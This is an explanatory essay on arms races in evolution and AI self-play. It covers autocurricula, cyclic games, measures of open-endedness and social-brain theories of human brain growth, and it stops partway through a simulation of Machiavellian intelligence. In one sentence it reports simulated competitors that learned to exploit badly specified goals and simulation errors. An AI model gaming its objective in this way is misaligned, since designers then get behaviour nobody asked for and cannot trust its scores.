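# Arms races as a source of open-ended ability in evolution and in AI self-play

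## What an arms race is and why it might build ability

In evolutionary biology, an arms race is a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations in which each side's change creates pressure on the other to change. Cheetahs catch the slower gazelles, so the gazelles that survive to breed are faster, and slow cheetahs then go hungry. Biologists apply the term to predators and prey, to parasites and hosts, and to rivals within one species. Arms races are one form of coevolution, in which two or more populations evolve as part of each other's environment. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea for programs that learn by competing with one another. The idea is attractive in both fields for much the same reason. A population or program can gain only so much ability from a fixed problem, but it faces new problems as its rival improves.

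### Selection, learning and a rival that changes

Natural selection changes a population over generations. Individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Reinforcement learning instead changes a single program, the agent, which observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions) so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the goal as maximizing the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

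Evolution and reinforcement learning both work without foresight, amplifying whatever already works slightly better than the alternatives. In an unchanging environment, both tend to run out of improvements to amplify. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents in small, fixed worlds end up repeating the same actions in the same states, so they generate no new experience and stop learning. In large worlds, by contrast, a complicated behaviour that would earn a reward may be so unlikely to happen by accident that it never occurs during training and so is never reinforced.

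An adapting opponent changes the first of these situations, because the opponent is part of the problem. In a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who always dives left, the taker should shoot to the other side. Once the keeper learns to cover that side, the same shot is a bad one, even though nothing else has changed. Game theorists call the strategy that scores highest against a given set of opposing strategies the best response to them. When opponents learn, the best response can change during training. An objective whose best solution changes in this way is called nonstationary.

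### Races in nature

In 1979 the British biologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, set out how such moving targets might affect evolution. In a passage that Wadhawan (2013) reproduces in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, they argue that a lineage adapting only to climate and terrain would follow these back and forth, and that any change in one direction would be as likely to reverse as to continue. When lineages adapt to each other, however, an improvement in one prompts a counter-improvement in the other, which can keep each changing in one direction for a long time.

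Dawkins and Krebs classify arms races by whether the two sides belong to the same species, and by whether they are getting better at the same thing (a symmetric race) or at opposed things, such as attack and defence (an asymmetric race). Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks are in an asymmetric race between species. The hosts have become good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but remain oddly bad at spotting a cuckoo's nestling. Queen and worker ants are in an asymmetric race within a species, because their interests differ over how the colony should divide its investment in offspring. Their race is complicated because both draw on one gene pool. Competition between males is the standard example of a symmetric race. Symmetric races between species are probably unimportant, since competing species tend to diverge into different ways of life instead of escalating.

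Their best-known suggestion about which side gains the edge is the life-dinner principle: the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so selection should act harder on rabbits. The principle received little formal scrutiny until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) put it into equations in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* and found that it holds only if all else is equal, which it seldom is. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so an individual rabbit may rarely meet a fox, whereas every fox depends on rabbits all its life. With enough prey per predator, selection acts harder on the predator, and the predator gets ahead.

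Their second model implies that arms races in general need fairly well-matched rivals. Each animal has a running speed, speeds within each species have a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins the encounter. A small change in a species' average speed then changes the chance of a kill by an amount proportional to e^(−d²/4), where d is the gap between the two averages. This effect is greatest when the gap is zero and falls to about 2% of its maximum at a gap of 4. When one species is far ahead, selection for speed therefore weakens on both, because a small gain in speed rarely changes who wins.

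Arms races also end. Dawkins and Krebs list four possible outcomes: one side goes extinct, one side reaches its optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own, both sides reach a mutual optimum, as flowers and bees may have, or the two sides cycle endlessly. They did not think that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

### The problem problem

Forty years later, Leibo, Hughes and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind took up the idea in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They were responding to what they call the "problem problem": an agent can become only as capable as its training environments demand, and people have to build those environments one by one.

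In their example, a lone player has a 19-by-19 Go board and a supply of black stones, and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge. Anyone who practises will find it, and after that there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones block Black's expansion and Black has to respond to them. The result is Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same size, and almost all the added difficulty comes from the other player.

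Companies now face this shortage when they train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that making good tasks is a key bottleneck. Most of their sources' price estimates ran from $200 to $2,000 per task, and in September 2025 The Information reported that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. Tasks must also be the right difficulty. If a model solves a task every time or never, all its attempts get the same score, so training has no basis for favoring one approach over another. The same is true of the foxes and rabbits, but unlike an evolving rival, a task does not get harder by itself.

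Leibo and colleagues propose that interacting learners can supply the sequence of challenges by generating them for one another as they adapt, with no designer choosing the tasks. They call this sequence an autocurriculum. They define a challenge as any change in how well a policy does relative to the alternatives. The change may be harmful, as when a predator's prey evolve a defence, or favourable, as when a few animals drift to an island without competitors.

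The argument rests mainly on two ideas. The first is "exploration by exploitation". Designers of learning agents normally face a trade-off between using the best action known so far and trying others that might be better. If opponents keep changing, an agent that always takes the best-looking action will still meet new situations, because the value of its actions keeps changing too. The second idea is a distinction between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Deciding to defend instead of attack is a single choice, but learning to defend may take thousands of well-timed movements. Each time an opponent switches strategy, the learner faces a new problem of execution, so even a game with few strategic options can demand a good deal of skill.

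A challenge is exogenous if it arises between units on the same level, such as two players, two species or two ant colonies, and endogenous if it arises among a unit's own parts. In cancer, for example, cells multiply in ways that damage the body they belong to. Villagers may likewise overgraze their common pasture. The village may solve this by punishing overgrazers, but punishing takes effort, and everyone would prefer that someone else do it. Solving one such dilemma tends to create another, so cooperation also generates new problems.

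The paper, whose subtitle calls it a manifesto, offers a hypothesis with examples, some of which don't fully support it. Early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen and so transformed the conditions for later life, but that shows one innovation creating one new world, not a continuing series. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) still holds the bolder view that in theory an autocurriculum allows unbounded innovation, limited only by the strategies the environment permits and the agents' capacity to learn. Those two limits could be very tight or very loose. Its evidence includes simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to use tools. The word "autocurriculum" is now also used where opponents are not the source of the curriculum. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of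 Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, apply it to a system in which an AI model watches videos of the agents and picks their next task, neither too easy nor too hard, with no final task in view.

### A ladder and a circle

Whether a race leads anywhere depends a great deal on the shape of the game, and two toy games mark the extremes.

In the first, every player has one number, skill, and the player with the higher skill tends to win. Advantage is therefore transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C, and all players can be ranked in a single order. The Elo system for rating chess players uses this model. It gives a player's chance of winning as s(d), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and s is the logistic function, s(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), up to a choice of scale. Equal players each win half the time, and the curve flattens towards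 0 and 1 as the gap grows.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that on a ladder, more skill helps against every opponent. The choice of opponent still affects how much a learner can find out. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 between equals and about 0.007 at a gap of 5, so an agent that trains against a much weaker rival wins nearly always and gets almost no indication of which changes help. A beginner who plays a grandmaster learns little because they nearly always lose. Self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, avoids both problems because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. TD-Gammon, an early success of self-play, was the first backgammon program to play competitively with human experts.

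The second game is rock-paper-scissors. If an agent starts by always playing rock, the best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. After three successful rounds of learning, the agent is back to playing rock. Leibo and colleagues describe this kind of cycle as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". Each version beat the one before it, so a record of wins over the latest opponent would look like unbroken progress, even though the last version is no better than the first.

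Balduzzi and colleagues consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players could swap roles. They prove that any such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games are purely one or the other. Self-play relies on the transitive part. It rests on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, which is false when the cyclic part is large.

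The usual remedy for this circling is opponent memory, which keeps past opponents, or the ability to beat them, in play. An agent that must face rock, paper and scissors together cannot gain an advantage by switching to any one of them, so its best option is to mix the three equally. This stops the circling but yields no new skill. Leibo and colleagues also give memory a large role in human history. They suggest that other animals have autocurricula, but only humans have a culture that lasts long enough to keep old solutions from being lost and rediscovered. In a later paper, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, are less optimistic about competition alone. They cite evidence that in purely competitive two-player games, the range of worthwhile policies shrinks as skill rises, leaving a small set that beat one another in a cycle.

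### The smallest race with costs

Even a perfect ladder may not go up for ever, because skill costs something. Muscle needs food, brains need a lot of it, and computation needs electricity. A small model, made up here purely as an illustration, shows the effect. Two rivals compete for a prize worth b. One has skill x, the other skill y, and the first wins with probability s(x − y), a logistic form that Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, analysed for contests ranging from lawsuits to wars. Skill costs c·x²/2, whatever the rival does, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The first rival's payoff is

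b·s(x − y) − c·x²/2.

Raising x pays as long as the extra chance of winning is worth more than the extra cost, and the best x is where the two balance: b·s′(x − y) = c·x, with s′ the slope of the logistic curve. If both sides do this and end up equal, then x − y = 0, the slope is 1/4, and

x = b/(4c).

With b = 8 and c = 1, the answer is 2, and the path to it looks like an arms race. If both sides start at zero and take turns making their best reply, the first goes to about 1.33, the second to 1.86, and the first to 1.99, after which the steps are tiny. Each side still wins half the time, but the average payoff has fallen from 4 to 2 because both now spend effort on skill that cancels out. Neither side can gain by cutting back alone, and one that dropped back to zero would get less than 1.

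So the race did build ability, from 0 to 2, and then stopped at a point that depends on the cost of skill. If skill had no cost, the race would never stop. Running speeds in the model by McLean and colleagues can rise without limit because the model leaves out costs. A lower cost does not always mean a longer race. With c = 1/2 the formula gives 4, but at that level competing uses up the whole expected prize and a rival would do slightly better by giving up, so the balance cannot hold. *Arms races in evolution*, a 1983 paper on animal contests with costs of this type, reports a related difficulty in earlier versions of its model, which had no evolutionarily stable strategy if each animal's level of armament was exact.

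A model that represents skill as a single number can only show competitors getting better at the same thing. It cannot represent a rival that stops running and learns to climb trees. The larger hopes for arms races rest on this sort of change, in which a new ability alters what the contest is about. One question is whether competition keeps producing new abilities, or whether it usually settles, cycles or comes to require too many resources. The other is whether people who set up such contests on purpose can predict which abilities competition will produce. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention simulated competitors that surprised their designers by learning to exploit badly specified goals and errors in the simulation, abilities that nobody had asked for.

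## What counts as open-ended, and how it is measured

Whether competition keeps producing new abilities depends on what counts as new and what counts as an ability. Researchers broadly call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful forms or skills with no known stopping point. Their exact definitions differ, partly because they use the term for continuing change, continuing novelty, growing complexity and growing general ability.

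A process can show change, novelty, complexity or growing ability without showing all four. The learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors changes forever but produces nothing new after its third strategy. A bird population whose song drifts over the centuries may keep producing new songs that are no more elaborate than the old ones. A peacock's tail may become more elaborate while improving only the peacock's ability to attract peahens. Ability can also grow while complexity falls, as when a programmer replaces a long program with a shorter one that handles more cases. General ability means doing well at tasks beyond those that selection or training acted on. The usual measures of open-endedness track change, novelty and complexity, and none measures general ability directly.

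### Counting what lasts

One influential set of measures is based on the idea that useful inventions last. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) first choose which components to follow, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. They then calculate diversity (the number of components present), total activity (the sum of the counters) and mean activity (total activity divided by diversity). If three genes have counters of 100, 40 and 10, diversity is 3, total activity is 150 and mean activity is 50. They also calculate new activity, which includes only components that have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

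Useless components sometimes last too, by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside a computer model. Each birth or death in the model triggers one in the shadow, and the mutation rate is the same, but the creatures that breed or die in the shadow are chosen at random. Persistence in the shadow is therefore due to luck, and only the excess persistence in the model counts as adaptation. Bedau and colleagues then use long-term trends to place each system in one of three classes.

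| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral shadow; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at some intermediate settings |
| 3. Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Its diversity levelled off at every setting tried. In the fossil data, by contrast, the number of families rose over the long run despite mass extinctions, both in a catalogue of 7,111 families of all kinds of organisms and in one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Part of that rise may be an illusion, because more fossils are available for study from recent periods than from older ones.

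In this scheme, a quantity is "unbounded" if the highest value it has reached, divided by the time elapsed, tends to something above zero as time goes on. It must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. A quantity that grows as the square root of time counts as bounded, even though it eventually passes any ceiling.

### Geb and the tests it passed

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in the unbounded class. The British computer scientist Alastair Channon then tested Geb, a simulated world of 20 by 20 squares. Each agent's genes direct the growth of its neural network. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. Geb has no score set by a designer. An agent's success depends entirely on what it and the other agents do, so all adaptation is coevolution.

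The early part of a run looks like an arms race. The first type to dominate moves in tight circles, killing and mating at the same time, which makes it hard to attack. Next come "rebels", which turn to face the circling agents and hold their direction while trying to kill and reproduce. Later types differ from these, but Channon could not work out what most of them were doing.

Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001) that Geb was the first artificial system to reach the unbounded class without continuing human input. The paper also identifies two faults in the test. Over a long run, the shadow population drifts so far from the real one that comparing them becomes meaningless. Mean activity is also a poor measure when diversity is limited, because a single gene that never disappears can push the mean up forever. When Channon used the median instead, the excess over the shadow appeared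 to be bounded, but Channon trusted neither result while the shadow was faulty.

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon published a revised test that resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps. A gene's counter goes up if the gene survives in Geb but not in the shadow, goes down in the reverse case, and stays the same if it survives in both. To pass, a system needs a continuing supply of newly useful genes as well as unbounded growth in total and median activity. Geb passed in most of 20 runs, but three runs effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small population, which never exceeded 400.

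The result is weaker as evidence of growing ability. The program limits how many different genes can be in use, so diversity could not grow without bound. Instead, the genes' accumulated persistence grew. Channon reports in a later review, *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, that the complexity of Geb's agents increases when the limits on population and network size are raised, but only logarithmically. If the trend held, making the world a million times wider, with room for quadrillions of agents, would give an individual only about 53 active genes, compared with around 20,000 protein-coding genes in a roundworm.

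Others have examined whether the test is too easy. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) presented toy models that were said to pass it, and argued from their "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must involve something more. Channon disputes that they passed, because one had less new activity than its shadow, the other had lower mean activity, and Maley had followed both only through their initial growth. Stout and Spector later built unlifelike systems to try to fool the revised test, but none succeeded.

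Subtracting the shadow can change the result. In the Tree of Life Simulation, agents hunt one another on a grid and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) tracked the simulation's genes through 20 runs of two million steps. Total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After they subtracted the shadow, it was bounded in all 20, and new activity was mostly zero. They judged the curves by eye, and testing whole individuals or species, which they did not do, might have given a different answer.

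### Separate scores for change, novelty and complexity

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes another weakness of activity counts. Selection can preserve a gene unchanged, and if more than half the genes in a population persist this way, even median activity will grow without bound. The paper proposes instead to score each property separately and treat open-endedness as a matter of degree.

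Their procedure starts with a filter. A genome counts only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later, and parts of the genome that make no difference to fitness do not count. The program then calculates four scores:

- Change is the number of surviving genomes that were absent at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that have never appeared at any earlier check.
- Complexity is the largest number of useful sites in any one genome.
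- Ecology is the diversity of the surviving types, which is highest when many types are about equally common.

A population that cycles between old forms scores on change but not on novelty. The scores can also move in opposite directions. In one experiment on 20-bit strings, complexity quickly reached its maximum of 20 and stayed there. Penalising individuals for being too similar raised change, novelty and ecology but lowered complexity. In Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs, complexity rose and then fell when the programs only had to copy themselves, since simpler code copies faster. When the programs also earned rewards for logic tasks, complexity kept rising to the end of the runs. Channon objects that a genome that lasts a long time is not necessarily useful, so the filter cannot replace a neutral shadow.

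Designers of learning agents measure open-endedness by counting problems instead of genes. In POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), each agent learns to walk across its own obstacle course. The program makes new courses by altering those that agents already handle well, discards any that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It periodically tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent with a copy of any that does better. Courses and agents therefore develop together, but courses are not rewarded for defeating agents.

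*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) judges novelty in a way meant to work outside obstacle courses. It treats an environment as novel if it ranks the agents in a new order. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first where there are stumps to step over. The paper then keeps a running total of new environments. An environment is counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when it appeared and some agent later solved it (*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, 2022).

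The total can never fall, so the informative part is how fast it rises. In the original POET, it levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of training, but in the enhanced version it kept rising almost in a straight line. The original described its courses by a few hand-picked numbers, such as stump height and gap width, so it was probably running short of new problems. The enhanced version used neural networks to generate far more varied terrain. Even there, the total can rise without any single agent becoming more versatile, because different specialists can solve different courses.

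### An observer who learns

A definition that applies to any kind of output comes from Google DeepMind. For Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The system produces a series of items, which might be strategies, designs or scientific papers. After seeing the first t items, the observer predicts item number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. E stands for the average over chance. The output is novel if

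for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later item that is harder to predict. The output is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, seeing more of the series always improves the prediction of any given later item.

A repeating cycle is not open-ended. Once the observer has recognised the pattern of rock, paper and scissors, every later move is equally easy to predict, and further watching cannot reduce an error that is already zero. Random noise on a television screen is not open-ended either. The observer can learn that all patterns are equally likely, but after that each new frame is exactly as unpredictable as the last. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the picture may keep surprising the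 observer, but earlier channels do not help to predict the next one, so the series is not learnable.

A series of strategies can meet both conditions if each strategy keeps all the tricks of its predecessors and adds one. Let the error be the number of tricks in a strategy that the observer has not yet seen, so an observer who has studied the first t strategies has an error of T − t on a later strategy T. After studying ten strategies, the observer misses one trick in the eleventh and 40 in the fiftieth, so the series is novel. After studying 40, the observer misses only ten in the fiftieth, so the series is learnable.

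The same sum also describes a random walk, in which a walker takes one step left or right at random each second. The best guess about the walker's position at a later time T is its position at the present time t, and the average squared error of that guess is again T − t. The walk therefore satisfies the definition if the observer measures error this way. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, so they could reply that nobody should choose the walker's position. But a neutral shadow is meant to remove this kind of drift, and the definition has no equivalent step.

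Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how much the observer knows and can learn. A strong Go player may find successive versions of a self-play program both surprising and instructive. A perfect player who looked only at how often each version won against perfect play would find nothing new. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from the program's moves.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new capabilities for roughly a month before they began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that period. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every terrain the program can generate.

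Some researchers doubt that any such definition can work. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a computer simulation, discusses Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside whatever measure people set beforehand. Bedau and colleagues had conceded something similar, since their method requires choosing components before counting starts. If single cells began to form bodies, a count of cell types might reflect the change only indirectly. Hughes and colleagues reasonably answer that the question becomes testable once the observer is fixed, but they also require the observer to fix the measure of error in advance. Someone who scores a game only by wins and losses will miss a new style of play that wins just as often.

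### What a finite run can show

All these definitions refer to an unlimited future, but every experiment ends. Diversity also cannot grow forever, because memory is limited, as is the number of atoms in nature. Channon therefore recommends a more modest test, in which researchers raise the physical limits when growth stops and run the system again to see whether it reaches a higher ceiling. They should then report how far they tested this, for example up to a given population size or number of generations.

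A longer record helps, but two very different futures can fit the same past. Take two invented curves for fitness at time t:

f(t) = (1 + 5t)^0.1 and g(t) = 1 + 0.85t/(t + 7.65).

The curves f and g differ by less than 2% between t = 10 and t = 50. But g can never reach 1.85, while f has no upper limit. By t = 1,000, f is about 2.34 and g about 1.84. Someone who saw only the range from t = 10 to t = 50, with slightly noisy measurements, could easily choose the wrong curve.

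In the best-known experiment on long-term evolution, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving separately for more than 60,000 generations. The bacteria have become fitter, but by smaller and smaller steps. In 2013 Wiser and colleagues found that a power law, which keeps rising, fitted the data better than a curve that levels off. Dolson and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison over the common habit of judging by eye whether a graph has flattened. The better fit is evidence that the bacteria were not close to a ceiling, but it does not prove that there is none, since a curve that levels off much later might fit equally well. A power law with shrinking gains would also count as bounded under Bedau and colleagues' definition, because it grows more slowly than in proportion to time.

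The bacteria made these gains in flasks without predators or viruses, where they compete with one another for food. Some coevolution still occurs, because in several populations the success of one type depends on how common another is, and in one case types have specialised on different foods. But long-lasting improvement alone does not show that there was an arms race. To attribute the improvement to an arms race, an experimenter needs a comparison in which the rival does not adapt.

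### Why a rising rating can mislead

Many competitive programs have a simpler measure of progress, an Elo rating, but it can rise indefinitely even when no player improves. Suppose that rock, paper and scissors each win 75% of games against the strategy they beat, and that a learner keeps switching to the best response to its previous version. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points on the chess scale. If each version plays only its predecessor, the tenth version will have a rating about 1,700 points above the first. The Elo formula then predicts that the tenth version would win over 99.99% of games against the first, but it would win only half because both play rock.

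If all ten versions play one another, their ratings are nearly equal and the illusion disappears. But ratings depend on which players are in the pool. In a league where most players choose scissors, rock has the highest rating. If those players switch to paper, rock will lose that place even though it has not changed.

A high average can also hide a serious weakness. Hughes and colleagues mention strategies that beat strong Go programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Such a strategy does not affect a program's rating until an opponent in the pool uses it.

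Even when higher-rated players reliably beat lower-rated ones, a rising rating shows only growing skill at that game. A chess program can gain hundreds of rating points and still be unable to play draughts. To find out whether competition has built general ability, researchers have to test the agents on tasks from outside the contest, as they did with simulated hide-and-seek players.

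## Human brains: how social competition could cause runaway growth

The human brain is the best-known case of evolution producing general ability. Humans do well at many tasks their ancestors never faced, from solving equations to flying aircraft. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, estimate that brain size increased by more than 250% in under three million years, with much of the increase in the last 500,000. Some biologists think an arms race between humans caused this growth.

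The growth needs explaining because large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth more dangerous. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, as Dunbar (1998) points out in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*. It needs energy all day, even when its owner has no hard problem to solve. Selection should therefore shrink any brain that is bigger than it needs to be. Dunbar uses this argument against theories that primate brains grew because bodies grew, or because mothers had spare energy for the fetus. Spare energy may explain how an animal could support a larger brain, but if the animal gained nothing from that brain, it would do better to use the energy for something else.

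For a long time, the usual explanation for large human brains was that intelligence helped with practical tasks such as making tools, hunting and finding food. Flinn and colleagues object that many other species hunt, live on savannas and survived the same climate swings without evolving anything like a human mind.

### From lemurs to Machiavelli

The alternative is that the hardest problems primates face come from dealing with other primates. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) traces the idea to 1953, when Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested that the social manoeuvring they saw in male baboons might select for intelligence. In 1966 Alison Jolly described lemurs that had a rich social life but seemed inept with objects. She suggested that complex societies might have come first and led to the evolution of intelligence, whereas most researchers assumed that intelligence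 had made complex societies possible.

Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed this into a fuller argument in *The social function of intellect* (1976). Apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but Humphrey watched wild gorillas for two months and saw nothing in their lives that called for such ability. Food was plentiful, predators were few, and the gorillas mostly ate, slept and played. Even chimpanzees that fish for termites with sticks seem to learn the technique by trial and error or by copying their elders. Practical problems also reward intelligence only up to a point, because an animal that can already feed itself reliably gains little from being cleverer.

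Humphrey thinks complex groups arose because the young need a long childhood among experienced adults to learn how to live in their habitat. But animals that share food and mates have conflicting interests. Each gains from keeping the group intact but also from outmanoeuvring the others. An animal that tries to influence another has to plan for several possible responses, as in chess.

This becomes an arms race because an animal's opponents belong to its own breeding population. If outwitting them brings more offspring, the genes behind that skill spread, and the next generation is harder to outwit. Humphrey called this a "ratchet". It would stop when bodies could support no more intelligence or, more probably, when social disputes took up so much time that animals could not make up for it by being more productive in the rest of the day.

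In 1988 Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted the early papers alongside newer studies in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The primatologist Frans de Waal had already used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose allies. Byrne gives the example of a young monkey that sees an adult with good food and screams. The youngster's mother, who outranks the adult, drives the adult away, and the youngster gets the food. Byrne stresses that the label also covers friendship, reconciliation and mutual help, as long as these ultimately benefit the animal or its kin.

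None of this explains why humans in particular became so clever, since chimpanzees scheme too and early humans probably did not live in larger groups than other apes. Around 1990 the biologist Richard Alexander proposed an explanation, which Flinn and colleagues develop. He argued that as early humans became better at coping with predators and hunger, other people became the main obstacle to a person's success. In his words, humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". They competed largely in coalitions, so they had to work well with allies as well as anticipate opponents, and each coalition that improved made competition harder for the rest.

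Flinn and colleagues argue that the limits on this race were unusually weak. Male guppies with larger and brighter tails attract more females but also more predators, which limits how large and bright the tails can become. Flinn and colleagues see no such limit on the complexity of human social life, and they expect better-organised groups to be better at living off the land too. The claim about limits seems too strong, since brains still need energy and Humphrey's point about time applies to humans too. The claim about living off the land is more persuasive, because a brain that helps to feed its owner makes up for some of the energy it uses.

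### Outwitting rivals or keeping a group together

In 1998 Dunbar treated "Machiavellian intelligence" and "social brain" as two names for one hypothesis, but Dunbar and Shultz (2017) separate them in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* They describe the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis as being about individuals competing to take food and mates from one another. The social brain hypothesis, in its strict sense, is that primates live in groups to solve a problem in their environment, chiefly predators, and need large brains to hold those groups together.

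A herd of grazing animals soon drifts apart because some need to keep feeding when others need to rest. To stay together, primates have to give way to one another and resist doing what suits them at that moment. They also need allies. Dunbar describes coalitions as a balancing act, in which an animal tries to keep others from harassing it without driving them away and losing the benefits of the group.

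Dunbar and Shultz object that the Machiavellian hypothesis doesn't explain why an animal would stay in a group where others exploit it. They add that the hypothesis should also apply to antelope, which live in large herds with plenty of neighbours to exploit but do not scheme or have large brains. This is a good argument against exploitation as the origin of group living, but it is less damaging to Humphrey, who thought groups formed for other reasons and the ratchet started afterwards. Byrne's answer to the antelope example is that many herds are temporary gatherings, and social scheming needs animals that know one another as individuals.

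The two hypotheses differ in when brains should stop growing. Suppose a group of 40 is enough to keep leopards away. Its members then need brains large enough to hold 40 animals together, and larger brains would use more energy without making them safer. Brain size would rise to that level and stay there unless the predators changed. If animals instead succeed by being cleverer than their neighbours, no fixed level is enough, because the neighbours improve too. Flinn and colleagues base their case for runaway growth on this difference between absolute and relative ability. In the race they describe, individuals cooperate a great deal, but their coalitions still compete with one another.

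A race for relative advantage can still be short. In the simple cost model, two equal rivals soon reached a level at which more skill was no longer worthwhile. Verbal arguments cannot show how far a social race would go or how long it would take.

### Genes, tricks and contests between males

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of early human social groups. Individuals could learn social strategies, called memes, that help males win contests with other males. Genes set two brain traits. Learning ability, a, runs from 0 to 1 and governs how easily an individual picks up a new meme. Cerebral capacity, c, is roughly the number of memes a brain can hold, up to a maximum, c_max, of 16, 32 or 64.

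Both traits carry a cost. A child survives to adulthood with probability

v = exp{−½[(a/2)² + (c/(2c_max))²]}.

This is 1 for a child with a = c = 0 and about 0.78 for a child with the highest possible values of a and c. A value of 0 for either stands for the brain at the start of the process, not for having no brain.

The simulation then works as follows:

- Males occasionally invent memes. Each meme has a usefulness and a complexity, and the more useful ones tend to be more complex.
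- Other males copy them. A male learns a meme faster if he has high learning ability, if the meme is simple and if many others know it. He almost stops learning once his brain is full.
- Males compete in pairs. The chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in the total usefulness of their memes, the same type of curve that chess ratings use. Memes that both males know cancel out.
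- Winners father more children. A male who wins half his contests has the equivalent of one mate, and a male who wins them all has 5, 10 or 20, depending on the setting.
- Children inherit their parents' genes, with rare mutations, but have to learn memes for themselves.

Every population starts with both traits at zero and no memes. Gavrilets and Vose ran 40 simulations of about 30,000 generations for each of 243 combinations of settings, and found three phases.

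In the dormant phase, almost nothing changes for thousands of generations. The ability to learn and the room to store a meme are each useless without the other, and even a male with both gains nothing unless he meets a meme to copy. Otherwise the traits only reduce survival, so selection removes them. A population leaves this phase when, by luck, one trait persists long enough for a mutation to add the other, and both last long enough for their carriers to learn something useful. With realistic settings, this takes about 5,000 to 25,000 generations. It happens sooner in larger populations and when more genes affect each trait, because both lead to more mutations.

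In the "cognitive explosion" that follows, some males can copy memes, so memes spread instead of being lost with their inventors. Because there is now more to learn, males with still greater learning ability or capacity win more contests. Brains and the stock of memes grow together, reaching high levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

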